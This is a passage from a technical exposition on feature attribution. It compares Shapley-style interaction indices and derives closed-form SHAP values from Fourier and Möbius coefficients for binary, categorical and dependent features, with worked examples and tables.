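Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object to this inflation. In one of their examples, a model has three features, each worth 1 alone, and adds a bonus c when all three are present. They expect the pairs to share the bonus and get c/3 each, but the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. The excess grows with the number of features that interact. For the AND function of n players, the pair scores sum to n/2, although the function only goes from 0 to 1.

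One remedy is to keep the pair scores and subtract half of each from the Shapley values of both players. This restores the sum. *n-Shapley values*, which *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists among the alternatives, extend the idea of an efficient variant to higher orders. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the correction for pairs and reject it, because it can make a feature's own score negative even though the feature adds 1 on its own. In their example, the corrected score is 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but then the scores would not add up.)

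The other remedy is to choose a maximum order ℓ in advance and divide f(all players) − f(∅) among the sets of at most ℓ players. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap do this in different ways. Faith-Banzhaf also has a maximum order, but its scores need not add up to f(all players) − f(∅).

### The Shapley–Taylor index

The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues assigns each set with fewer than ℓ players its Möbius coefficient, which is the set's joint effect when no other players are present. Sets of exactly ℓ players, the top order, share the remaining value. If all players arrive in random order, the share of such a set S is its average joint effect when added to the players who arrive before the first member of S.

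The AND function of a set T with more than ℓ players then contributes to just one set of size ℓ in each order, namely the last ℓ members of T to arrive. Each subset of that size is equally likely to come last, so they share the coefficient equally. With C(t,ℓ) for the number of ways to choose ℓ players from t, the Möbius formulas are

I_ST(S) = m(S) if |S| < ℓ

I_ST(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / C(|T|,ℓ) if |S| = ℓ

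Efficiency follows at once, because the index distributes every Möbius coefficient exactly once.

The top order is also an average of the curve I_p(S), weighted by ℓ(1−p)^(ℓ−1), the density of the first arrival time among ℓ players. This density is higher at small p, so the index gives more weight to small coalitions. For ℓ = 2, the mean of p is 1/3, compared with 1/2 under uniform weighting.

For |S| < ℓ, the Fourier formula is just the conversion formula for m(S), so supersets of every degree contribute. For |S| = ℓ, the weight of F(T) is (−2)^ℓ times the average of (1−2p)^(|T|−ℓ) under this density. Kang and colleagues write the result as

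I_ST(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} F(T) · Σ_{k=ℓ}^{|T|} (−2)^k · C(|T|−ℓ, k−ℓ) / C(k,ℓ)

For ℓ ≥ 2, the density is asymmetric, so the two halves of an odd power no longer cancel and there is no parity rule. For pairs (ℓ = 2), the inner sum simplifies to 4 divided by the largest odd number that does not exceed |T|, which gives weights of 4, 4/3, 4/3 and 4/5 for degrees 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the three-player game, the pair {1,2} has a Fourier coefficient of 0 and the triple has a coefficient of 1, so the pair's interaction index is 4/3.

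*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that averaging over orders with any probability distribution would be efficient, because the scores already add up within each order. Choosing all orders with equal probability makes the index symmetric.

### Faith-Banzhaf

The two Faith indices come from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, who start from regression. They look for scores E(T), one for each set of at most ℓ players, such that the scores of all the sets inside a coalition add up to roughly its value:

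f(S) ≈ Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤ℓ} E(T)

The scores are then the Möbius coefficients of a fitted function g of degree at most ℓ. Faith-Banzhaf minimises the squared error with all coalitions weighted equally. For ℓ = 1, this is the additive fit whose slopes are the Banzhaf values. Marichal and Mathonet credit Hammer and Holzman with the solution for ℓ = 2, and Grabisch and colleagues with the solution for higher orders.

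With Fourier coefficients, the solution takes a few lines. Let G(T) be the Fourier coefficients of g. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error over all coalitions equals the sum of the squared differences between coefficients:

2^(−n) · Σ_S ( f(S) − g(S) )² = Σ_{|T|≤ℓ} ( F(T) − G(T) )² + Σ_{|T|>ℓ} F(T)²

The last sum does not depend on g, whose coefficients above degree ℓ are all zero. The other sum is smallest, at zero, when G(T) = F(T) for every set up to size ℓ. The best fit is therefore the original spectrum cut off at degree ℓ. Converting what is left to Möbius form gives the index:

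I_FB(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_{T⊇S, |T|≤ℓ} F(T)

At |S| = ℓ, only T = S remains and the score is the Banzhaf interaction. Below the top order, coefficients of even and odd degree both count, up to the cut-off. In Möbius form, the same index is

I_FB(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) · Σ_{T⊃S, |T|>ℓ} C(|T|−|S|−1, ℓ−|S|) · 2^(−(|T|−|S|)) · m(T)

The spectrum also gives the quality of the fit. Truncating the three-player game at degree 2 removes one coefficient, F({1,2,3}) = 1, which accounts for 1 of the total variance of 5. The fit therefore explains 80% of the variance, and it misses every coalition's value by exactly 1. It puts both the empty and the full coalition at −1, when their true values are 0 and −2. The scores therefore do not add up to the total change of −2. The fit's constant term is −1, and the other six scores sum to 0.

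### Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap solves the same regression under the constraints and weights of Charnes and colleagues, which give Shapley values when ℓ = 1. The fit matches f exactly on the empty and the full coalition, so the index is efficient. Tsai and colleagues derive the solution in Möbius form:

I_FS(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) · [ |S| / (ℓ+|S|) ] · C(ℓ,|S|) · Σ_{T⊃S, |T|>ℓ} [ C(|T|−1, ℓ) / C(|T|+ℓ−1, ℓ+|S|) ] · m(T)

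For player 1 in the three-player game, with ℓ = 2, the factor in front of the sum is −(1/3)·2 = −2/3, and the ratio inside the sum for the triple is 1/4. Their product is −1/6, so the score is 2 − (1/6)·(−8) = 10/3.

At the top order, a parity rule does hold. Tsai and colleagues show that the score of a set of ℓ players is the average of I_p(S) when p follows a Beta(ℓ,ℓ) distribution. This distribution is symmetric around 1/2, so sets T for which |T|−ℓ is odd cancel, just as they do for Shapley interactions. For pairs at ℓ = 2, working out the averages gives

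I_FS({i,j}) = 4 · [ F({i,j}) + (1/5) · Σ_{|T|=4} F(T) + (3/35) · Σ_{|T|=6} F(T) + … ], over sets T that contain both players

The corresponding weights in the Shapley interaction index are 1, 1/3 and 1/5. Faith-Shap gives less weight to high degrees because Beta(2,2) is more concentrated near p = 1/2, where only F({i,j}) contributes.

Below the top order, the rule fails. A lower-order score is the joint effect of S in the fitted function when nobody else is present, so it belongs to p = 0, where (1−2p)^k equals 1 for every k and nothing cancels. For a single player in a three-player game with ℓ = 2, the formula works out as −2F({i}) − 2F({i,j}) − 2F({i,k}) − (2/3)F({i,j,k}), in which even and odd degrees both appear. In general, substituting the Fourier–Möbius conversion into the formula of Tsai and colleagues gives a weight for F(T) that depends only on |T|, |S| and ℓ. If |T| ≤ ℓ, the weight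 is (−2)^|S|. If |T| > ℓ, it is

(−2)^|S| + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) · [ |S| / (ℓ+|S|) ] · C(ℓ,|S|) · Σ_{r=ℓ+1}^{|T|} C(|T|−|S|, r−|S|) · [ C(r−1, ℓ) / C(r+ℓ−1, ℓ+|S|) ] · (−2)^r

Software can tabulate these weights once and then go through the Fourier list without expanding each set into all its subsets. The terms of the sum alternate in sign and grow quickly, so at high degrees it is safer to compute the weights with exact fractions.

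### When the maximum order covers the whole list

Suppose the surrogate has no Fourier coefficients above degree ℓ. Its Möbius coefficients above ℓ are then zero too, so the sums over |T| > ℓ in both Faith formulas vanish and each score is m(S). The same result follows from the regression, because a surrogate of degree at most ℓ is its own best fit, with zero error for any choice of weights. Shapley–Taylor scores also reduce to m(S), because at the top order only T = S contributes.

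This happens easily with recovered lists. If the largest set in the list has five players, the fifth-order Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley–Taylor scores are all the same. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions average over the presence of other players, so they generally still differ from the Möbius coefficients for sets smaller than the largest ones.

### The same game under every index

The table gives all the scores for the three-player game. Shapley–Taylor and the Faith indices have ℓ = 2, so they have no score for the triple.

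| Set | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 4/3 | 2 | 2 | 10/3 | 4 |
| {2} | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| {3} | 0 | −8/3 | −2 | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 0 | −4 | −4 | −8/3 | −4 | −4 |
| {2,3} | 0 | −4 | −4 | −8/3 | −4 | −4 |
| {1,2,3} | −8 | −8 | −8 | – | – | – |
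| Sum | −2 | −18 | −16 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The interaction between players 1 and 2 is 4, 0 or 4/3, depending on where their curve, 4 − 8p, is evaluated or averaged. The Möbius coefficient is the curve's value at p = 0, which is 4, and the Banzhaf interaction is its value at p = 1/2, which is 0. The Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap average the curve over distributions centred on 1/2. Because the curve is a straight line, its average equals its value at the distribution's mean, so both indices are also 0. Shapley–Taylor uses a distribution with mean 1/3, which gives 4 − 8/3 = 4/3. With more players the curves bend, and the indices that are 0 in this row would generally take different values.

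Player 3 never raises the output of any coalition, yet Faith-Shap gives it a single score of 4/3 and Faith-Banzhaf gives it 2. These scores are regression coefficients and make sense only together with the pair scores. The fit has no term for the triple, so it spreads the triple's penalty of 8 over the pairs. The resulting pair penalties are too large when only two players are present, and the single scores compensate for this.

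Combining the scores gives back the ordinary attributions, which makes a good test of an implementation. If each pair's Faith-Shap score is split equally between its members, player 3 gets 4/3 − 2 − 2 = −8/3, its Shapley value. The same split also gives the Shapley values with Shapley–Taylor, and the Banzhaf values with Faith-Banzhaf. For higher orders, each member of a set of size s gets 1/s of the set's score with Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor, and 1/2^(s−1) with Faith-Banzhaf.

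### Choosing an index

All five indices are linear, treat interchangeable players alike and give a score of zero to any set that contains a player with no influence. Together with efficiency, these properties uniquely determine the Shapley value for single players, but they don't determine a unique index for sets. Each index therefore needs a further condition, and much of the disagreement in the literature is about which condition is natural.

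| Index | Efficient | Condition that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | Recursion, starting from Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | No | Recursion, starting from Banzhaf values |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | Sets smaller than ℓ get nothing from larger ANDs |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Scores are the best fit of order ℓ |
| Faith-Banzhaf | No | Best fit of order ℓ, and merged players' scores add |

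The recursion, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, sets the score of a pair {i,j} to player i's value when j is always present minus i's value when j is always absent. In the three-player game, player 1 has a Shapley value of 2 in both cases, so the pair {1,2} scores 0. Tsai and colleagues find this condition less natural than Shapley's own and argue that it mainly serves to make the index unique. But it does correspond to a question people ask about models, which is whether one part matters more when another is present.

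The condition on merged players requires that when two players become one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. The Banzhaf value and the Banzhaf interaction index both have this property, but the Shapley value does not. If players 2 and 3 always appear together, the merged player has a Banzhaf value of −2, the sum of their separate Banzhaf values. Its Shapley value is also −2, but their separate Shapley values sum to −10/3. The property is useful for text, where the same word may count as one player or as several tokens.

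Dhamdhere and colleagues defend the Shapley–Taylor index with the majority game. With at least three voters, every pair has a Shapley interaction of zero, even though a majority requires voters to act together. Shapley–Taylor at ℓ = 2 gives single voters zero and divides the total value of 1 equally among the pairs. Tsai and colleagues respond with a game in which 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 for friction. Tsai and colleagues expect a score near 1 for each person and near −0.1 for each pair.

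Two people have a joint effect of 1.9 if nobody else is there, because the task can then start. With one other person present, their joint effect is −1.1, and with more it is −0.1. The scores therefore depend heavily on how much weight each index gives to the empty coalition:

| Index | Weight on the empty coalition | Score of a pair | Score of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 18% | 0.1 | 0 |
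| Shapley interaction | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | −0.091 | 0.95 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | −0.113 | 0.51 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.2% | −0.113 | 1.08 |

The Shapley interaction index is zero for the majority vote and the team task for the same reason. When all players are interchangeable, averaging a pair's joint effect over coalition sizes produces a telescoping sum, which reduces to the marginal contribution of the last player to join minus that of the first, divided by n−1. In both games, the first and last players contribute nothing, so the index is zero regardless of what the players in between contribute. This is a weakness if the behaviour of interest occurs at medium coalition sizes.

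The team game counts against Shapley–Taylor more strongly. If friction rises to 0.2 per pair, the full team of 11 produces nothing and every Shapley–Taylor score is zero, even though any team of two to ten people has a positive payoff. However, the objection that Dhamdhere and colleagues raise against Shapley interactions also applies to Faith-Shap. In their example with a three-way bonus c, Faith-Shap gives each pair c/2 and each feature 1 − c/6, the same numbers that they reject.

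The indices differ in how well their scores predict the model's output. At ℓ = 2, Faith-Banzhaf explains 80% of the variance in the three-player game, Faith-Shap 73% and Shapley–Taylor 47%. Shapley–Taylor matches the empty coalition, the single players and the full coalition exactly, but is off by 8/3 on each of the three pairs. Kang and colleagues found the same ranking on film reviews of 16 to 31 words, where second-order scores explained 93%, 89% and 46% of the variance, in the same order. Their test favours Faith-Banzhaf because it used uniformly random masks, and Faith-Banzhaf is defined to minimise error over such masks. They also estimated each index from samples, so part of the gap between the indices is estimation error.

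Tsai and colleagues also argue that Faith-Shap takes fewer model evaluations to estimate. For 15-word reviews, it reached a given accuracy after about 890 evaluations, compared with 2,800 for Shapley–Taylor and 4,000 for Shapley interactions. Once a coefficient list is available, this advantage disappears because all five indices are exact sums over the same list. The choice of index can then depend only on the question being asked, although errors in the coefficients affect some indices more than others.

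The Banzhaf interaction is the simplest choice for testing whether particular words or heads work together, since it is a rescaled Fourier coefficient. The Shapley interaction is better if behaviour with nearly everything present or nearly everything absent should count more. Faith-Shap is arguably the better choice for dividing a prediction into parts that add up, as long as readers see the single and pair scores together. Shapley–Taylor suits problems where the empty coalition is a meaningful starting point, but a prompt with every word masked rarely is. Faith-Banzhaf is optimal by construction as a compact model of the response to random masking.

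Every score from the last three indices should be reported with the maximum order ℓ, because the score can change with ℓ. In the same game, for example, player 3's Faith-Shap score is −8/3 at ℓ = 1, 4/3 at ℓ = 2 and 0 at ℓ = 3.

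## Closed forms when the whole model has been transformed

So far, each list of coefficients has described the value function of one input or one set of components, so explaining a second film review requires a new list. If all inputs have the same features, as in tabular data and biological sequences, one can instead recover a single list for the model itself and reuse it. FourierSHAP does this, and Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) give its formulas in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, the later version of their paper on amortised SHAP values.

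Let h(x) be a model with n binary features. Its Fourier expansion is

h(x) = Σ_T ĥ(T) · (−1)^⟨T,x⟩

where ⟨T,x⟩ is the number of features in T that equal 1. The hat separates these coefficients from F(T), which belong to the value function f. In h, a 0 is an ordinary feature value and does not mean that the feature is absent.

To explain an input x*, we build its value function from h. Present features keep their values from x*, and absent features take theirs from a background point z. Averaging over a background dataset D gives

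f(S) = (1/|D|) · Σ_{z∈D} h(x* on S, z elsewhere)

The Shapley values of this f are the SHAP values that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. By efficiency, they sum to h(x*) minus the average output over the background.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

The formula above uses marginal, or "interventional", replacement, which fills in the absent features regardless of the values of the present ones. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes it as the most common choice. Conditional, or "observational", replacement draws the absent features from their distribution given the values of the present ones.

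Suppose two features are always equal in the data, each being 1 half the time, and the model outputs the first one. For x* = 11, marginal and conditional replacement both give f(∅) = 1/2 and f({1}) = f({1,2}) = 1. To compute f({2}), marginal replacement draws the first feature independently of the second, so f({2}) = 1/2 and the Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. Conditional replacement sets the first feature equal to the second, so f({2}) = 1 and both Shapley values are 1/4.

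Gorji and colleagues illustrate the difference with loan decisions, where marginal values point to the features an applicant could change to get a different decision, while conditional values point to the features whose observed values help predict the decision. They trace much of the confusion between the two to Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP values by conditional replacement but approximated them with KernelSHAP, an algorithm that computes the marginal version.

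Researchers still disagree about which version is right. Janzing and colleagues reject the conditional version because it can credit a feature that the model never uses, as in the example. Chen and colleagues defend both, calling marginal values true to the model and conditional values true to the data. Marginal replacement, however, queries the model on inputs that may never occur. With the background point 00, the coalition {1} produces the input 10, although the two features are always equal in the data.

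FourierSHAP uses marginal replacement.

### FourierSHAP's formula

Take the parity function of a single set T and a single background point z. With no features present, the input is z and the function equals (−1)^⟨T,z⟩. Features then switch one by one to their values in x*. A switch flips the sign if the feature belongs to T and x* and z differ on it. Otherwise nothing happens. Writing A for the set of features in T on which x* and z differ, we get

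f(S) = (−1)^⟨T,z⟩ · (−1)^|S∩A|

So the value function is, up to a sign, the parity function of A, whose Shapley values we already know. If |A| is odd, each member of A gets −2 · (−1)^⟨T,z⟩ / |A|. If |A| is even, every feature gets zero.

This is Lemma 1 of Gorji and colleagues, who prove it by counting. They fix a feature i in A and group the coalitions without i by how many of A's other members they contain. Each group turns out to have a total Shapley weight of 1/|A|, and the contributions alternate in sign from one group to the next, which gives the same alternating sum as before. (In the paper, A leaves out feature i, so the denominator is |A| + 1.)

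Adding up the parity functions and averaging over the background gives their Theorem 2:

φ_i = −(2/|D|) · Σ_{T∋i} ĥ(T) · Σ_z (−1)^⟨T,z⟩ / |A|

The inner sum covers only the points z that differ from x* in feature i and in an odd number of T's features altogether.

For example, let the model consist of the single frequency T = {1,2,3} with coefficient 1, and let x* = 111. The point 000 differs from x* in all three features, so each gets −2/3. The point 001 differs in two features, an even number, so it contributes nothing. A background of these two points therefore gives each feature −1/3. These values sum to −1, which satisfies efficiency because h(111) = −1 and the two background outputs, 1 and −1, average to 0.

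Other backgrounds give other answers for the same model and the same input:

| Background points | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2 |
| 000 and 001 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| 000, 001 and 011 | −8/9 | −2/9 | −2/9 | −4/3 |
| All eight points | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |

In the third row, the point 011 differs from x* only in feature 1, which takes the whole change of −2 for that point.

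With k coefficients, |D| background points and n features, explaining one input takes Θ(n·|D|·k) time, because the algorithm updates n attributions for each combination of coefficient and background point. For 200 coefficients, 100 background points and 40 features, this is about 800,000 updates, with no further queries to the model. Gorji and colleagues also wrote two faster versions. One stores the signs (−1)^⟨T,z⟩, which do not depend on x*. The other visits only the features in T, so the running time depends on the degree instead of n. The coefficients do not depend on the background, so they can be reused when it changes.

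The coefficients must be the numbers that multiply (−1)^⟨T,x⟩. The paper is easy to misread on this point because its Fourier expansion includes a factor of 1/√(2^n), but Theorem 2 uses the same symbol for the coefficients of an expansion without that factor. Following both definitions literally makes the SHAP values about 90 times too large with 13 features and about a million times too large with 40, an error that the efficiency test detects immediately.

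### A uniform background

The formula becomes much shorter if the absent features are independent fair coin flips. A parity function then averages to zero as soon as one member of T is absent, because that member is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If all of T is present, the function has its value at x*. Hence

f(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} ĥ(T) · (−1)^⟨T,x*⟩

This is a Möbius expansion. Up to a sign that depends on x*, the model's Fourier coefficients are the Möbius coefficients of the value function:

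m(T) = ĥ(T) · (−1)^⟨T,x*⟩

Splitting each of them equally among the members of its set gives

φ_i = Σ_{T∋i} ĥ(T) · (−1)^⟨T,x*⟩ / |T|

There is no sum over background points, and even-degree coefficients count as much as odd-degree ones.

The three-player game shows the difference when treated as a model of three binary features, where 1 means "present" in the original game. The column of Fourier coefficients then gives the model's coefficients: −1 for {1}, 1 for {3}, −1 for each of {1,3} and {2,3}, 1 for {1,2,3}, and 1 for the empty set.

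| Input | Background | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 000 only | 4/3 | −2/3 | −8/3 | −2 |
| 111 | Uniform | 1/6 | −5/6 | −7/3 | −3 |
| 110 | Uniform | 11/6 | 5/6 | 7/3 | 5 |

The first row repeats the Shapley values of the original game, where absent features were set to zero. In the second row, feature 1 gets 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The −1/2 comes from the pair {1,3}, which the odd-only rule would ignore. The third row is for a different input and uses the same list, with only the signs changed. Feature 3 now has a positive score because its value is 0, which avoids the penalty of 8.

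The odd-only rule still holds, but it applies to the value function's coefficients F(T). If the background is the single point 000 and the input is 111, the value function has the same coefficients as the model, so the rule applies directly to ĥ(T). With a uniform background, the two sets of coefficients differ. One could convert the Möbius coefficients m(T) into F(T), as Fumagalli and colleagues do for general games, and then apply the odd-only rule to get the same result.

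Theorem 2 gives the same result. When z is uniformly random, each member of T differs from x* with probability 1/2, so the number of differences is odd half of the time, regardless of the size of T. When it is odd, the members of A share a total of 2 · (−1)^⟨T,x*⟩; otherwise they receive zero. The average total is (−1)^⟨T,x*⟩, and by symmetry each member of T receives an equal share of it.

For the XOR of two features and the input 11, both features get an attribution of zero with the background 00. With a uniform background, each gets −1/4, because the output is 0 for this input and 1/2 on average. Changing the background can therefore reveal even-degree effects, but the scores then measure the output against a different baseline.

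The interaction indices can also be computed from the Möbius form, since each has a formula in terms of m(T). However, the shortcuts for Banzhaf scores no longer apply to the recovered list. A feature's Banzhaf value is now the sum of ĥ(T) · (−1)^⟨T,x*⟩ / 2^(|T|−1) over all the sets T that contain it, instead of −2 times a single coefficient. But the value function has exactly as many nonzero Möbius coefficients as the model has Fourier coefficients, so the conversion does not expand sets into their subsets, and the work does not double with each degree.

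### Features with more than two values

A DNA position has four possible letters and a protein position has twenty. Gorji and colleagues make such data binary with one-hot encoding, which uses one indicator for each possible letter at each site. GB1, a protein dataset with four sites, becomes 80 binary features. The players are then indicators rather than sites, so a coalition can contain some of a site's indicators without the others. If x* has alanine at a site where z has cysteine, turning on only the alanine indicator in z produces a site with both amino acids.

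Lemma 1 can be adapted to avoid these impossible inputs by treating all the indicators of one site as a single player, so that they switch together. The parity function of T is a product with one factor of ±1 for each site. If A is the set of sites whose factors differ between x* and z, the lemma's argument and formula stay the same, and each site gets one score.

One can also transform the categorical model directly. With an alphabet of size q, we number the letters from 0 to q−1 and replace the factor −1 with ω = e^(2πi/q), a complex number whose q-th power is 1. A frequency is a vector y with one entry between 0 and q−1 for each site, and

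h(x) = Σ_y ĥ(y) · ω^⟨y,x⟩, where ⟨y,x⟩ = y_1x_1 + … + y_nx_n

The degree of y, written |y|, is the number of its nonzero entries. For q = 2, the expansion is the ordinary Fourier one.

Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024), in *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, start from this expansion and replace absent letters with uniformly random ones. Their algorithm, SHAP zero, has three steps. It first multiplies each coefficient by ω^⟨y,x*⟩, which moves the sequence x* to the origin. It then converts the result into q-ary Möbius coefficients M(k). Each of these belongs to a particular set of substitutions k in x*, and gives the part of their joint effect that smaller sets of the same substitutions do not explain. Finally, it combines the Möbius coefficients into attributions. For Shapley values, the combination is

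φ_i = −Σ_{k: k_i≠0} M(k) / ( |k| · q^|k| )

The factor q^|k| appears because random letters produce a given set of |k| substitutions with probability 1/q^|k|. The sign is negative because keeping the original letter at site i prevents the substitution. The same Möbius coefficients also give Faith-Shap interactions.

Tsui and colleagues give the computational complexity as O(s²(2q)^ℓ) for s Fourier coefficients of degree at most ℓ. For 200 coefficients of degree 5, this expression is about 1.3 billion for DNA (q = 4) and 4 trillion for proteins (q = 20). They say a more direct map, without the Möbius step, may exist.

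For the uniform value function, it does. The powers of ω over all q letters sum to zero whenever y_i is nonzero, so averaging over an absent site removes every frequency that involves it, exactly as in the binary case. What remains is

φ_i = Σ_{y: y_i≠0} ĥ(y) · ω^⟨y,x*⟩ / |y|

This takes at most s · ℓ additions for all the sites together, or 1,000 in the example, whatever the alphabet size. For a real-valued model, the coefficients come in conjugate pairs, so the imaginary parts cancel. They may not cancel exactly in an estimated list, but keeping the real part is enough. Faith-Shap does not need the long route either. The ordinary Möbius coefficient m(T) of the value function is the sum of ĥ(y) · ω^⟨y,x*⟩ over all frequencies y whose nonzero entries are exactly at the sites in T, and the formula of Tsai and colleagues converts these coefficients into Faith-Shap indices.

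Consider a model of two DNA letters that outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. If A, C, G and T are numbered from 0 to 3, the model's only nonzero Fourier coefficients are 1/4 at each of the frequencies (0,0), (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1). For the sequence AA, the last three contribute 1/4 each, and the two sites split the total of 3/4 equally, so each gets 3/8. For AC, the three powers of ω are −i, −1 and i, which sum to −1. Multiplying by the coefficient 1/4 gives a total of −1/4, so each site gets −1/8. Both totals equal the model's output minus its average, which is 1/4 because random letters match a quarter of the time. The route through substitutions also gives 3/8 for AA, but it first turns the four Fourier coefficients into 16 Möbius coefficients.

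### Independent features with unequal probabilities

Few real features are uniformly distributed. Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, extends the direct sum to any product distribution, where the features are independent but can differ in their number of values and their probabilities.

The construction starts with a small set of functions for each feature. One is the constant 1, and the others have mean zero and are orthonormal under that feature's distribution. Multiplying one function from each feature gives a basis function Ψ_k of the whole input, where k records the choices and k_i = 0 means the constant. The coefficient ĥ(k) is the average of h(x) · Ψ_k(x) under the product distribution. If a feature with a non-constant factor is absent, Ψ_k averages to zero, so the same argument gives

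φ_i = Σ_{k: k_i≠0} ĥ(k) · Ψ_k(x*) / |k|

where |k| is the number of non-constant factors. The formula covers both direct sums above.

The AND of two binary features, each equal to 1 with probability p, can be written as x_1x_2 = p² + p·c_1 + p·c_2 + c_1c_2, where c_i = x_i − p. This separates the constant, the single features and the pair. For the input 11, each feature's Shapley value is p(1−p) + (1−p)²/2, which is 0.495 when p = 0.1, 0.375 when p = 0.5 and 0.095 when p = 0.9. The value is small at p = 0.9 because the output is usually 1, so there is little difference from the average to attribute to the features.

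Morales's basis depends on the background distribution, so a new background changes the coefficients. For binary features, one can keep the ordinary parity list and put the probabilities into the formula. Let s_j be (−1)^(x*_j), the sign that feature j has in x*, and let e_j be the average of that sign over the background. The presence-probability curve from the earlier sections then gives the Shapley value of feature i for the parity function of T:

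(s_i − e_i) · ∫_0^1 Π_{j∈T, j≠i} [ (1−p)·e_j + p·s_j ] dp

where p is now the probability that a feature is present. For fair coins, all the e_j are zero and the result is (−1)^⟨T,x*⟩/|T|. For a single background point, each e_j is 1 or −1, and the integral reproduces Lemma 1. In between, the integrand is a polynomial of degree |T| − 1, and for a set of five features, three well-chosen values of p give the exact integral.

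### Dependent features

Even when features depend on each other, FourierSHAP gives exact marginal SHAP values for whatever function the list represents. Its background points are complete rows of data, so the absent features keep their dependence on one another and lose only their dependence on the present ones. Morales's formula requires all features to be independent, and the paper lists dependent features as an open problem.

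Morales trained a network to predict strokes and found that, for patients under about 35, the feature with the largest SHAP values was whether they had ever been married. The paper calls this an artefact of imbalanced data and the close link between marriage and age. Filling in absent features from a product distribution ignores that link, so the value function includes the network's predictions for married ten-year-olds.

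*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) builds the dependence between features into the basis. Functional ANOVA decomposes the model into a sum of components h_A, one for each set A of features, with each h_A orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of A. For independent features, the components at x* are the Möbius coefficients of the value function, and Morales's basis functions already separate them.

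For dependent features, Ferrere and colleagues use functions of the form

b(x) = Π_{i∈A} σ_i(x_i) / P(x_A)

Here σ_i is 1 at one chosen category of feature i, −1 at its last category and 0 at all others, and P(x_A) is the joint probability of the values of the features in A. Dividing by P(x_A) makes orthogonality hold, because it cancels the same probability in the expectation and leaves a sum over feature i of 1 − 1 = 0. For fair, independent binary features, b(x) is the parity function of A multiplied by 2^|A|, so the coefficients again need rescaling before use in the other formulas.

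Functions that belong to different sets are generally not orthogonal here, so computing the coefficients requires solving a linear system with one unknown for each possible input. The matrix holds the inner products between the basis functions, and the right-hand side holds their inner products with the model. Ferrere and colleagues consider this feasible up to about 10,000 possible inputs. The attribution of feature i is the sum of h_A(x*)/|A| over the sets A that contain i.

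These scores are a third generalisation of SHAP values, and in general they match neither the marginal nor the conditional version. If two features agree most of the time and the model depends only on the first, the second scores zero, as it does with marginal replacement. But when features both interact and are dependent, the decomposition can give different scores from marginal replacement.

The decomposition is unique only if every combination of categories can occur, which is rare in real tables. The Mushrooms dataset, for example, has 22 features and about 10^14 possible combinations, of which 8,124 appear. When combinations are missing, many sets of basis functions describe the model equally well on the observed data. Ferrere and colleagues go through the basis functions in order, starting with single features, and keep each one that adds something new. If two features are identical,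 whichever comes first gets all the credit. In one of their tests, the model is the sign of x_1 − x_2 + 0.5·x_3, where x_3 always equals x_2. The procedure leaves out x_3, although the model uses it.

Missing combinations also undermine the orthogonality. In another of the paper's examples, two binary features take the values 00, 01 and 10 but never 11. The pair's basis function then has a mean of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 instead of 0, because the term for 11 is missing. The procedure does not need that function here, but with three or more categories it can select functions like it, and the attributions then may not sum to h(x*) minus the mean output.

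For large tables, the procedure stops after a fixed number of basis functions and divides the unexplained remainder equally among all the features. This restores the sum, but the equal shares don't reflect which features caused the remainder.

### What remains hard

Continuous features do not fit any of these expansions directly, so their values are usually sorted into bins. Morales's stroke model, for instance, takes age, blood glucose and body-mass index in eight ranges each. The formulas are then exact for the binned model, but they give the same result for two patients whose values all fall in the same bins.

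Decision trees are easier because they only compare features with thresholds. Gorji and colleagues suggest giving each comparison in the tree its own binary variable. The tree then has an exact Fourier expansion, with degree at most its depth d and at most 4^d coefficients. They describe this encoding as crude, since it can produce as many variables as the tree has nodes, and they leave a closed form for the original features to future work. A closed form follows if each feature controls all of its own comparisons, just as a protein site controls all of its indicators. Replacing a patient's age then updates every comparison that involves age, and Lemma 1 applies to the features whose factors change. The result is exact for marginal replacement and needs no bins.

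For neural networks with continuous inputs, the difficulty is choosing how fine to make the bins. The right choice depends on how quickly the network's high-frequency components fade, and Gorji and colleagues know of suitable bounds only for networks with a single input. Morales uses the ordinary Fourier transform for continuous inputs and bounds the error from dropping high frequencies, but this bound alone does not give a way to compute SHAP values. Ferrere and colleagues leave continuous features to future work.

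Conditional replacement raises a more basic problem. For the parity function of T, the value of a coalition S is

(−1)^⟨T∩S,x*⟩ · E[ (−1)^⟨T∖S,x⟩ | x agrees with x* on S ]

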